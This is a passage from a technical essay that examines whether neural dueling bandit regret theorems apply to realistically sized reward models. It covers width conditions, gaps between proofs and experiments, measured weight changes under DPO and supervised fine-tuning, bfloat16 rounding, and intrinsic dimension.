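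Even with the factor restored, the derivation of the radius assumes that the data loss is never negative, but here it can be. With ρ = 0.8, a label that arrives and favours the first option has y = 1.25, and a lead of 3 for that option gives a loss of −0.70. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and only the ridge penalty limits that growth.

A weaker bound on the radius still holds, but it grows with T instead of √T. At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty, which has norm λ‖θ_t − θ₀‖, balances the gradient of the data term. Each comparison adds at most a constant times √L/(ρ√m) to the data gradient, so the radius is at most of order T√L/(ρλ√m). With this radius, the lemmas give a gradient drift that grows as T^(1/3) and a linearization error that grows as T^(4/3). These happen to be the exponents that Verma and colleagues print, so with delayed labels their argument really would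 need a width of order T^14.

### Ten thousand comparisons

The next table gives the widths for 10,000 comparisons, with every constant and every quantity other than T set to 1. The last column gives the number of comparisons that a width of 4,096 would cover.

| Proof | Width | Width for T = 10,000 | Comparisons covered at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB, whole regret proof, slips corrected | T^16 | 10^64 | 1.7 |
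| Neural dueling bandits, as printed | T^14 | 10^56 | 1.8 |
| Neural dueling bandits, exponents corrected | T^10 | 10^40 | 2.3 |
| NeuralUCB, radius and ellipsoid only | T^7 | 10^28 | 3.3 |
| Last-layer exploration, comparisons | T^6 | 10^24 | 4 |
| Last-layer exploration, numerical rewards | T^3 | 10^12 | 16 |

The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so a layer of 10^56 units would have about a million units per atom. Even the smallest width in the table is more than 200 million times 4,096. For the 155,577 comparisons that Driss and colleagues used, T^3 is about 4 × 10^15.

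Setting the other quantities to 1 understates the width the theorems require. With depth L = 3, λ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1, and the logarithms included, the largest of Verma and colleagues' conditions requires a width of about 10^72, with the unstated constant still set to 1. This condition is very sensitive to depth because it contains L^21. Just bringing the radius into the range where the lemma on linearization error applies requires a width of about 9 × 10^14.

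At a width of 10^56, the radius is 2 × 10^(−26) and the norm of the initial weights is about 1.4 × 10^28. The largest relative weight change is therefore about 1.4 × 10^(−54), which is too small to measure in any fine-tuned model. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds at a relative precision of about 10^(−16), so if the change were spread evenly over the weights, it would be lost to rounding.

These conditions also change what "sublinear" means. For a network of fixed width, the bound on the linearization error grows with the number of comparisons, and eventually the guarantee no longer holds. The theorems describe a series of networks, each wide enough for a horizon chosen in advance, but a pretrained model's width is fixed.

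The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model of width 4,096 may still train lazily and have low regret. A network could also have low regret without training lazily, by learning good features, but these proofs do not cover that case. Zhou and colleagues write that their width bound is probably not tight, and they ran their experiments with far narrower networks.

The theorems give no guarantee for reward models of realistic size. Correcting the exponents doesn't change this, nor would any plausible value of the unstated constants. With width 4,096 and 10,000 comparisons, even the T^10 version would need a constant of about 4 × 10^(−37).

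### Guarantees that assume a good predictor

Width does not appear in some regret guarantees. These guarantees assume a regression oracle, which is any procedure that predicts each option's reward before the outcome is known and whose total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the best function in some class by at most R. The class must contain the true reward function. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) turn such an oracle into a bandit algorithm. It usually picks the option with the highest predicted reward and picks each other option with a probability that falls as its predicted shortfall grows. With K options, the regret is at most of order √(K · T · R). If R grows like √T, this bound grows like T^(3/4), the rate that Zhou and colleagues quote for this approach.

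The argument uses neither fixed features nor a linearization, so it applies whether a network trains lazily or learns features. But it assumes what the tangent-kernel proofs try to show, that gradient descent on a network predicts well on data the algorithm itself selected. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier oracle-based algorithm, noting that implementing the oracle still requires modelling assumptions. Deb and colleagues (2023) use neural networks as the oracle and slightly perturb their predictions, which requires several forward passes per round, according to *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*.

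For a reward model, the natural counterpart of R is the excess cross-entropy loss on new comparisons. A developer could compute the loss on each new batch before training on it and add up the results. The excess is this total minus the loss that the true preference probabilities would give on the same comparisons. Those probabilities are known in a simulation but not for human annotators. A small excess would support a regret guarantee but would not show how far the weights moved.

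In 2020, Zhou and colleagues left it to future work to analyze their algorithm beyond the tangent kernel. The 2026 papers on last-layer exploration and delayed labels still assume an invertible tangent kernel matrix, so they also contain no regret proof for a network that learns features.

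## What bandit simulations show at small width

Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB with 20 hidden units over T = 10,000 rounds, although their lemmas call for a width of order T^7, or 10^28. In a footnote they describe the network as "relatively large, but not as large as theory suggests". NeuralUCB still had much lower regret than linear methods. The dueling bandit papers report similar successes, also with networks far too narrow for their theorems.

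Zhou and colleagues ran synthetic tests in which the algorithm chose among four random vectors of 20 numbers in each round. The reward of a vector x was 10(a·x)², ‖Ax‖² or cos(3a·x), plus noise, where a is a hidden vector and A a hidden matrix. They also turned four classification datasets into bandits, in which the options were the possible labels and a wrong label carried a penalty of 1. The classification runs used width 100 and lasted 15,000 rounds. Verma and colleagues used two hidden layers of width 50, offered five options per round, each a vector of five numbers, and drew each preference from the Bradley-Terry model.

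### The algorithm in the proof and the algorithm in the code

Width is only one of the differences between what these authors analysed and what they ran.

| | In the proofs | NeuralUCB runs | Neural dueling bandit runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty pulls weights towards | initial values | initial values | zero |
| Gradient features for the error bars | NeuralUCB: taken at the weights in use when the option was chosen; dueling bandits: taken at the initial weights | as in the proof | recomputed at the current weights for all past pairs |
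| Size of the exploration bonus | set by a formula | constant, best of four values | constant, 1 |
| Training | to the minimum, or close to it, every round | stochastic gradient descent every 50 or 100 rounds | 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds |

With λ and the unstated constants set to 1, Zhou and colleagues' formula multiplies the error bars by about 10^14 in round 10,000 of the synthetic test. They instead tried constant multipliers between 0.01 and 10. An algorithm that followed the formula would only explore, and its reward estimates would not affect its choices.

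The weight radius gives no useful limit either. At width 20 with λ = 1, it is 45 after 10,000 rounds, while the norm of the initial weights is about 6.5. The dueling runs have no such radius, and their penalty pulls the weights only weakly towards zero, with a coefficient of 1 where the theory would use ½mλ, or 25.

The proofs assume that the tangent kernel matrix is invertible. This assumption fails in these simulations because the matrix's rank cannot exceed the number of weights. Zhou and colleagues' small network has 420 weights, but its run contains 40,000 options. Verma and colleagues' network has 2,800 weights (without biases), so the matrix becomes singular after 560 rounds of five options.

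Later proofs have closed only part of the gap with the code. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* lowers the required width from T^14 to T^6, which is still far larger than any width in these experiments. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025), which extends the method to groups of users who share a reward function, keeps the T^14 conditions and again bases its proof on gradients at the initial weights.

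### Regret in the dueling experiments

Verma and colleagues compared their algorithms with three dueling bandits that assume a linear reward. The linear methods' regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and the neural versions did better without any tuning of their own. Both test rewards, 10(θ·x)² and cos(3θ·x), are the same for x and −x, and the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero. No linear function of x is correlated with such a reward, so the linear methods could not learn it. Almost any nonlinear model could beat them, whether or not its features change in training.

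*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) uses stronger baselines and the same network size, with 20 inputs and ten options. Its UCB version had lower average regret than every baseline on square, sine and cosine rewards. Two of those baselines also estimate the reward with a neural network but choose pairs differently, so the result is evidence about the method of choosing pairs.

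*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* tests its method on quadratic and cubic rewards with 20 options, and on 29 tasks that involve searching 500 candidate prompts for the one that makes a language model most accurate. The method had lower regret than versions that ignore late labels or fill them in with the network's own predictions. Again, the competing methods use the same network and differ in how they treat delays.

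Only *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* varies the width over a long run. It compares three rules for choosing a pair, at widths 500 and 1,000, on the square reward with five inputs and five options. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages it reports after 6,000 and 10,000 rounds.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Regret per round, width 500 | Regret per round, width 1,000 | Last 4,000 rounds, width 500 | Last 4,000 rounds, width 1,000 |
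|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option and its most promising rival | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Pair with the highest total score plus bonus | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Most uncertain pair among possible winners | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Choosing at random would give a regret of roughly 5 per round, so all six versions learned the task well. From round 2,000 to round 10,000, their cumulative regret grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0, less than the 2.2 that √T growth would give. Doubling the width raised the overall regret for two of the three rules but lowered the late regret for all three. This is weak evidence that width helps, because the results vary a lot between the 20 random seeds, and it isn't evidence about laziness, because a wider network can also represent more functions.

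The paper's test with more inputs is difficult to interpret. The reported regret is 6.05 per round, but the main text gives the number of inputs as 100 and the supplement gives it as 20. If the inputs were scaled to length 1, as the supplement describes, even random choices would give a regret below 6 per round, so the scaling was probably different in that run.

This algorithm also beat Verma and colleagues' method on the synthetic tasks. It took 1.7 minutes for 2,000 rounds, compared with 48.8 minutes for theirs, because it computes error bars from the last layer only. Its theorem requires a learning rate so small that the hidden layers barely move, about 10^(−33) for these runs if the unstated constant is 1. The experiments used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.01 (the main text and the supplement differ). Adam moves each weight by up to about the learning rate per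 step, so at 20 steps per round and a rate of 0.001, a hidden weight could move by its typical initial size within ten rounds.

### NeuralUCB against a version with frozen features

None of the dueling baselines keeps the tangent features fixed. Zhou and colleagues did test a fixed-feature baseline for numerical rewards. Their simpler variant, NeuralUCB₀, does ridge regression on the gradients at the initial weights, so it is exactly lazy. If training in NeuralUCB were close to lazy, the two should have had similar regret.

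NeuralUCB had lower regret than the version that used a fixed feature map from the tangent kernel. The trained network also had lower regret when both versions explored by occasionally picking an option at random, so its advantage does not depend on the error bars. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a trained network predicts rewards better than the fixed feature map.

Two of the synthetic rewards, 10(a·x)² and cos(3a·x), suit feature learning because they depend on the input only through a single direction a. A hidden unit can turn towards that direction during training, but a frozen unit cannot. With 20 inputs, the direction has only 20 coefficients, compared with 210 for a general quadratic function. Human preferences may not have such a simple structure, so the advantage may not be the same size for reward models.

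Separate tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. On the synthetic rewards, Zhou and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings for NeuralUCB₀, the frozen version, and, going by the ranges they list, 12 for NeuralUCB. They kept the best for each, which should have favoured NeuralUCB₀. But the two algorithms also start from differently drawn weights, and NeuralUCB₀ solves its regression exactly while NeuralUCB stops after a set number of gradient steps.

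Width is a more serious problem because, at width 20, the frozen version has to build the reward from the gradients of 20 random units, which only crudely approximate the kernel of a very wide network. A wide lazy network might have matched or beaten NeuralUCB. Zhou and colleagues included a kernel method, but it used a different kernel, and they stopped giving it new data after 1,000 rounds to save time. The infinite-width tangent kernel has an explicit formula, and its matrix for 10,000 observations would fit in 800 megabytes, so someone could run the missing comparison on a laptop.

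The results on real data are weaker still. To save memory, Zhou and colleagues kept only the diagonal of Z, the matrix that records past features. NeuralUCB needs Z only for its error bars, but NeuralUCB₀, the frozen version, also uses it to fit the reward. Suppose two features and the reward always equal 1. Ridge regression with the full matrix gives each feature a weight of about ½ and predicts about 1. With only the diagonal, each feature gets a weight of about 1 and the prediction is about 2. Gradient features are numerous and strongly correlated, so if the fit also used only the diagonal, it could have made NeuralUCB₀'s predictions much worse.

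### Two explanations for low regret

Low regret at small width could mean that narrow networks stay close to their linearizations and the proofs are loose, with bounds that overstate the error by many orders of magnitude. Or the networks may leave the lazy regime, and the algorithms may work for a reason the proofs do not describe. For example, the networks may learn better features while the algorithms recompute the gradients, which keeps the error bars roughly matched to the current features.

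For one of Zhou and colleagues' rewards, a short calculation rules out the first explanation. Take an input x of length 1. Let h be the vector of hidden activations and w the output weights of the units that are on. Then

score = √m · (w·h), and tangent kernel of x with itself = m(‖w‖² + ‖h‖²).

Because ‖w‖² + ‖h‖² is at least 2|w·h|, the kernel is at least 2√m times the size of the score. The reward ‖Ax‖² averages 20 over inputs of length 1. To predict a reward of 20, a network of width 20 needs a kernel value of at least 179. The kernel starts at about 40, so it must more than quadruple, however the network is trained. The bound does not require the kernel to change at widths of 400 and above, or for the other two rewards, which are usually below 1.

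Some recent designs deliberately avoid the lazy regime. The bandit experiment in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) uses a network with two hidden layers of width 100 and the μ-parameterization, which scales initial weights and learning rates so that features keep changing however wide the network is. By default, the algorithm rebuilds its uncertainty estimate after every gradient step.

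### Measuring laziness during a run

Regret cannot distinguish the two explanations because both predict low regret. This also limits the bandit test in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), which compares cumulative regret under different amounts of exploration to see whether assumptions from kernel theory help in realistic networks. Logging the tangent kernel or the linearization error while the algorithm runs would be a more direct test.

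*Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (2021) tracked the tangent kernel between two fixed inputs while a network trained on the Statlog shuttle data, at widths 50, 100, 500 and 1,024. The kernel changed less in wider networks, but it kept changing for a significant part of training, and the paper concludes that the tangent-kernel assumption does not hold. Zhou and colleagues' width-100 tests include the same dataset. The measurement supports the second explanation, but it follows a single kernel entry, involves no pairwise comparisons, and does not show whether the drift affected which options the algorithm chose.

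A similar log for a neural dueling bandit would be cheap. Before the first round, the experimenter fixes 300 pairs of options and saves each pair's initial score difference and the difference between its two gradients. For Verma and colleagues' network the gradients come to 840,000 numbers. After each retraining, two quantities are enough:

- the relative change in the 300 × 300 kernel matrix of these pairs, with and without rescaling it to its initial size, because a kernel that merely grows still favours the same functions;
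- the linearization error on the score differences, as a share of the differences themselves.

If both stayed at a few percent while regret was low, the proofs would merely be loose. If both were large, the low regret would need an explanation other than lazy training. Training a copy with frozen features on the same comparisons, from the same initial weights, would then show whether the change in features improved the choices.

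## How far fine-tuning moves the weights

When a language model's weights from before and after a training stage are both public, anyone can subtract one set from the other to measure how far they moved. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) did this for several families of open models. Training on preference pairs moved the weights by 0.04% to 0.14% of their norm, well below the 3.4% that the weight radius allows in the worked example at width 4,096. But these small changes affected the models' outputs hundreds to tens of thousands of times more than random changes of the same size, so a small change in the weights is weak evidence that the outputs changed little.

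### Distance and the number of weights changed

The relative weight change is the norm of the weight difference divided by the norm of the initial weights. Researchers also measure the share of weights that changed by more than some threshold, and that share depends heavily on the threshold.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) count a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 0.00001. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026; not the bandit theorist Verma) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. Suppose that standard deviation is 0.02, and an update changes each weight by a random amount of typical size 0.00002, so the relative weight change is 0.1%. About 62% of the weights then count as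 changed under Mukherjee and colleagues' threshold, but none do under Verma's, which is 20 times higher here.

Two results that seem to conflict may both be right. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of a language model's weights. Verma calls this a folk claim because no weight crossed the higher threshold in either of two runs.

### Measurements by training stage

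Shiromani's preference-trained models went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Most had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Verma's runs used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, such as an answer checker, computes the reward. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model, with 421 million weights, that takes a multiple-choice question and outputs one number for each option.

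| Model and training | Source | Relative weight change | Stored weights left identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised (two versions) | Shiromani | 15–16% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised | Shiromani | 3.9% | not given |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Shiromani | 2.6% | not given |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO (two versions) | Shiromani | 0.04–0.09% | 67–79% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Shiromani | 0.08% | 76% |
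| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | Shiromani | 0.09% | 48% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | Shiromani | 0.14% | 26% |
| 14B model, verifiable rewards, all weights trained | Verma | 0.10% | not given |
| 32B model, verifiable rewards, low-rank adapter | Verma | 0.015% | not given |
| Multiple-choice encoder, supervised | Khan and colleagues | 0.44% | 16% |

Shiromani gives about 10% as the typical distance for a supervised stage, which is roughly right for Olmo 3 but too high for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Verma prints the two overall figures as 0.001010% and 0.000145%, but the table treats them as fractions because the figures for individual parts of the network make sense only that way. The 14B model's weights moved seven times as far as the 32B model's, probably in part because of the adapter, but the runs also differed in model size, numerical precision and number of steps (200 and 100).

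Fine-tuning moved the encoder's weights, which started with a norm of 1,427.2, by a distance of 6.34. This raised the encoder's accuracy on held-out English questions from 72.9% to 92.6%.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted the changed weights in ten released models trained with seven algorithms, including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. The changed weights were spread over all layers, and the update to each weight matrix had nearly full rank. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights the same. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Further training on 27 billion tokens of selected text changed over 90% of the weights in the models, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%.

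### Policies as stand-ins for reward models

None of these models is a reward model with a scalar score. The DPO models are the closest substitute, because DPO minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. Its score for a response is

r = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. This score is zero for every response at the start of training, as the neural dueling bandit theorem requires.

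However, the DPO figures are a proxy only for the language-model layers of a reward model. DPO keeps the model's original output layer, whereas a reward model has a new layer that computes the score. That layer starts from random or zero weights, which may have to move a long way. If they start at zero, their relative change is undefined.

### What half precision hides

Developers usually release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight bits of precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If training raises a weight from one of these values by 0.00002, saving the model rounds it back. For weights above about 0.002, the spacing is wider than Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its saved value is identical after rounding. In the Tülu 3 8B DPO model, Shiromani found 76% of the weights exactly identical, and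 Mukherjee and colleagues found 81% identical within their tolerance.

A rough calculation suggests that rounding explains most of the difference between sparse and dense updates. If weights and their changes are both normally distributed, rounding would hide about 80% of the changes when the relative weight change is 0.085%, and about 1% when it is 15%. The measured shares are 48% to 76% for the three DPO models with relative changes near 0.085%, and 1% for the supervised Olmo 3 models.

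Shiromani also tested this directly by repeating the DPO training of OLMo 2 1B twice, with the published recipe and 32-bit weights. After rounding to bfloat16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were unchanged in the two runs, compared with 47.9% in the released model. In similar runs on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, almost every weight had changed before rounding.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute sparse updates to training data that resemble what the model would already write. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, since familiar data may produce small updates that rounding then hides. But their figure for Zephyr 7B is doubtful. They report 7.7% of weights unchanged, while Shiromani found 26% exactly identical. Counting nearly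 identical weights as unchanged can only raise the share, so the two studies probably compared Zephyr with different starting models.

They also repeated a DPO run, this time freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The resulting model matched the first run's final model on 94.0% of its weights and did at least as well on every test. This could mean that a small subnetwork does all the learning. But rounding could also explain the result, because freezing a weight has no effect if its updates would have rounded away anyway.

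Rounding does more damage if it happens during training. Some common setups update bfloat16 weights directly, without keeping a 32-bit master copy. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.000005, a weight of 0.02 would need a step about 12 times that size to reach the next bfloat16 value, so it never moves. In Shiromani's runs on the small Qwen model, this froze 90% of the weights at that learning rate and 99% at a tenth of that rate. With a master copy, the same training moved the model between 1.5 and 14 times as far. A reward model trained without a master copy could end close to its starting point because rounding erased most of its updates.

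### Learning rate and number of steps

With 32-bit weights, the learning rate largely determines the distance. Shiromani trained the small Qwen model for 600 steps at three learning rates, with these results:

| Learning rate | Relative change, supervised | Relative change, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 0.000005 | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| 0.00005 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

For DPO, raising the learning rate tenfold moved the weights about ten times as far. At the middle learning rate, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk, from 0.09% after 50 steps to 0.29% after 600 and 1.1% after 10,000.

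If every step had pushed a weight the same way, 600 steps at that learning rate would have moved it by about 0.003, or 15% of a typical weight of 0.02. The measured change was about 50 times smaller. A radius calculated from the number of steps and the largest step size is therefore a valid but very loose bound.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so the distance the weights move depends on the learning rate, and multiplying the loss by a constant barely changes the steps. Even when Shiromani averaged the log-probabilities over each response's length and raised β from 0.1 to 5, the DPO distance fell only from 3.0 to 2.7 thousandths. Under the same optimizer settings, the language-model layers of a reward model would probably move a similar distance, to within the factor of two to four by which supervised training and DPO differ at the two lower learning rates.

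The same effect appears within a single model, the encoder. Khan and colleagues trained its scoring layers at four times the learning rate of the rest. These layers contain 6% of the weights but account for about half of the squared difference between fine-tuned versions, or nearly four times as much change per weight as in the other layers.

### Comparison with the theorem's limits

The relative weight changes of the released DPO models are 24 to 90 times smaller than the 3.4% limit at width 4,096. The encoder's change is also well below that limit, but the supervised Olmo 3 models exceed it by a wide margin.

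But the theorem limits the absolute distance the weights move. For the encoder, which has a width of 1,024 and was trained on 2,818 examples, the limit is 3.3 with a ridge penalty of λ = 1, and the weights moved 6.34. That distance would be within the limit if λ were 0.27 or less. The training recipe that Khan and colleagues describe has no penalty towards the initial weights, so there is no correct value of λ to use.

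With 10,000 comparisons, the theorem requires a width of about 10^56 for the linearization bound to work. The largest relative weight change allowed at that width is 1.4 × 10^(−54), and the DPO models moved more than 10^50 times as far. The same measurements are well within the limit at a realistic width, but the bound is useless there.

### Why small changes have large effects

Shiromani measures the effect of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Let Δ be the whole weight update and α the fraction of it that one applies. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when α = 0, so its first-order term vanishes. The second-order approximation is

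KL ≈ (α²/2) · Var(JΔ).

Here JΔ is the vector of rates at which the tokens' logits, or scores before conversion to probabilities, change as α grows. The variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the original model. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and an update raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the variance of the logit changes is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005.

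The variance is near zero where the model is almost certain of the next token. This fits with earlier evidence: *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves over 80% of next-token distributions nearly unchanged.

To compare updates of different lengths, Shiromani averages this second-order term over a fixed set of texts and divides it by the square of the relative weight change. Shiromani then repeats the calculation at the same starting weights for random changes, drawing each weight's change from a bell curve. The leverage is the update's result divided by the result for random changes, so an update with leverage 1 affects the outputs as much as a random change of the same size. Since the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, a random change would have to be √6,165, or about 79, times as long to match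 an update with leverage 6,165. The last column below applies this conversion, which assumes that the second-order approximation holds over the whole distance.

| Update | Relative weight change | Leverage | Random change with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, late pretraining | 38% | 0.95 | 37% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, supervised | 16% | 5.7 | 39% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 0.09% | 6,165 | 6.9% |
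| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, verifiable rewards | 0.11% | 665 | 2.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 0.08% | 22,570 | 13% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 0.14% | 378 | 2.7% |

Supervised training moved Olmo 3 Instruct 183 times as far as DPO did. By effect on the outputs, the ratio is less than 6.

Trained changes have such high leverage because their effects add up. Gradient descent moves many weights in directions that push the same outputs the same way, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. The network of width 4,096 from the worked example is an extreme case. Moving its 8.4 million weights by a total distance of 0.009 along the gradient raises the score of one input by 1. A random change of that length typically alters the score by about 0.0003. The squared ratio of the first effect to the second, which corresponds to leverage, equals the number of weights. Real updates have to fit many inputs whose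 gradients differ, so their leverage is much lower.

To test this explanation, Shiromani kept the size of each weight's change but chose its sign at random. The resulting updates had at most about four times the effect of purely random changes, so the leverage depends mostly on the combination of signs and much less on which weights move. In another test, Shiromani deleted a random 90% of the changes that reinforcement learning had made to OLMo 2 1B and multiplied the rest by ten. The KL divergence between this model and the one with the full update was only 2% of the divergence that the full update had caused. The share of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changed.

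A small change in the weights can have a large effect on performance. In one of Verma's runs, training all the weights of a 14B model on mathematics moved them by 0.10%, and the model's average score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.458 to 0.222.

The same method would be simpler for a reward model, since a comparison has only two outcomes. If p is the initial probability that A beats B, the second-order term is ½ · p(1 − p) · (change in the score difference)². A developer would calculate that change from the gradients at the initial weights, then average the second-order term over held-out pairs.

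### Short distances and linearity

Lazy training typically has high leverage, because the scores change a lot while the weights barely move. But leverage is calculated entirely from the gradients at the starting weights, so it describes what the linearized model would do and does not show whether the real model followed it. Shiromani compared the second-order estimate with the actual KL divergence for six released updates. The two agreed to within about 6% for the four shorter updates, including a DPO update. This is encouraging, but an average over many texts can match even if individual outputs do not.

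Leverage fell as training continued in most of the supervised and DPO runs. In the 600-step DPO run at the middle learning rate, it fell from 198 to 92. Leverage would have stayed constant if the weights had kept moving in one direction, so the later steps must have gone in less consequential directions. A linear model trained by gradient descent also fits the most consequential directions first, so this drop is not a sign of feature learning.

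Some of the later movement is probably noise. Khan and colleagues trained the encoder four times with different random seeds. Pairs of the resulting models were about 0.47% apart, slightly more than the 0.44% that the first run had moved from the starting weights. Based on the angle between their updates, the runs shared only about 42% of each update's squared length.

We can't tell from the relative weight change whether training was lazy, because it depends on weights that may not affect the score. In the two-weight network that went from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the relative weight change was 100% and the linearization missed a third of the score. Adding a third weight of 1,000 that never affects the output lowers the relative weight change to 0.14%, the same as for Zephyr 7B, but the linearization still misses a third of the score. Large language models contain many weights that don't affect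 the output for a given prompt, such as the embeddings of tokens that do not appear in it.

For a smooth network, the linearization error is at most ½Hd², where d is the distance and H is the largest second derivative of the score along the straight line between the initial and final weights. The linearized score changes by gd, where g is the initial slope along that line, so the error as a share of this change is at most Hd/(2g). A short distance makes the share small only if H is not large compared with g, and neither number can be found by subtracting two checkpoints. Even the 16% move of Olmo 3 doesn't prove feature learning, because the linearization is exact at any distance if H is zero.

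A short distance does rule out large changes to many units at once. The encoder's weights have a typical size of 0.07, so the 1,024 incoming weights of a hidden unit have a norm of about 2.2. Turning this weight vector by a right angle takes a move of 3.1. The encoder's total distance of 6.34 is enough to do this to only four units, so the weight vectors of nearly all units must still point almost where they did before.

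Their activations may have changed much more. In the counterexample at width 4,096, changing the hidden weights by 1.1% of the network's norm doubled a layer's average activation for one input. The typical DPO weight change is about a tenth as large, but a pretrained transformer has many more layers across which small shifts could build up.

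## Intrinsic dimension: how many directions fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a few random directions in weight space. They found that RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, can reach 90% of its usual accuracy at recognizing paraphrases when training adjusts only 207 numbers. A score can be highly nonlinear even along a single direction, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning is close to linear.

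### Training along random directions

The method comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. For a network with D weights, it works as follows:

1. Freeze the initial weights θ₀.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length 1, and freeze it as well.
3. Set the weights to θ = θ₀ + Pz and train only z, a list of d numbers that starts at zero.
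4. Repeat with different values of d, and find the smallest one at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

This smallest d is the intrinsic dimension, or d90. If ordinary training gives 85% accuracy, the target is 90% of that, or 76.5%. Li and colleagues avoided a target of 100% because tiny random differences in accuracy then changed the measured dimension a lot.

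A simple example has 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These are only ten conditions, so ten random directions are enough to solve the problem exactly. A digit-recognition network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33.

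The measured value also depends on how one runs the experiment. Larsen, Fort and colleagues found in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) that it rises with the target accuracy and falls if the network first trains normally for a few steps. *The Goldilocks Zone* reports that it depends on the initial weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the learning rate can also affect it, because the optimizer may fail to find a solution that is reachable along the random directions.

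### Results on language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models on two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For each model and task, they tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000. A dense random matrix for RoBERTa-Large would need 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000, so they used a structured random transform that needs far less memory. The same d trainable parameters also controlled the weights of the new classification layer.

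They also tested a layer-wise variant, which uses some of the d numbers as scale factors, one per layer. The change to layer i is its scale factor sᵢ times its part of the random projection, so training can concentrate on the layers that matter most. Because each weight change is a product of two trained quantities, the reachable weights no longer form a flat subspace.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-wise | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-wise |
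|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

Larger models mostly needed fewer directions, although BERT-Large needed more than BERT-Base on MRPC with the plain method. With the layer-wise method, larger models also tended to need fewer directions on MRPC across eight model families. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six datasets every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension kept falling as pretraining went on, and it was higher for harder tasks. They conclude that pretraining teaches a model to represent new tasks compactly.

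### Larger models and preference data

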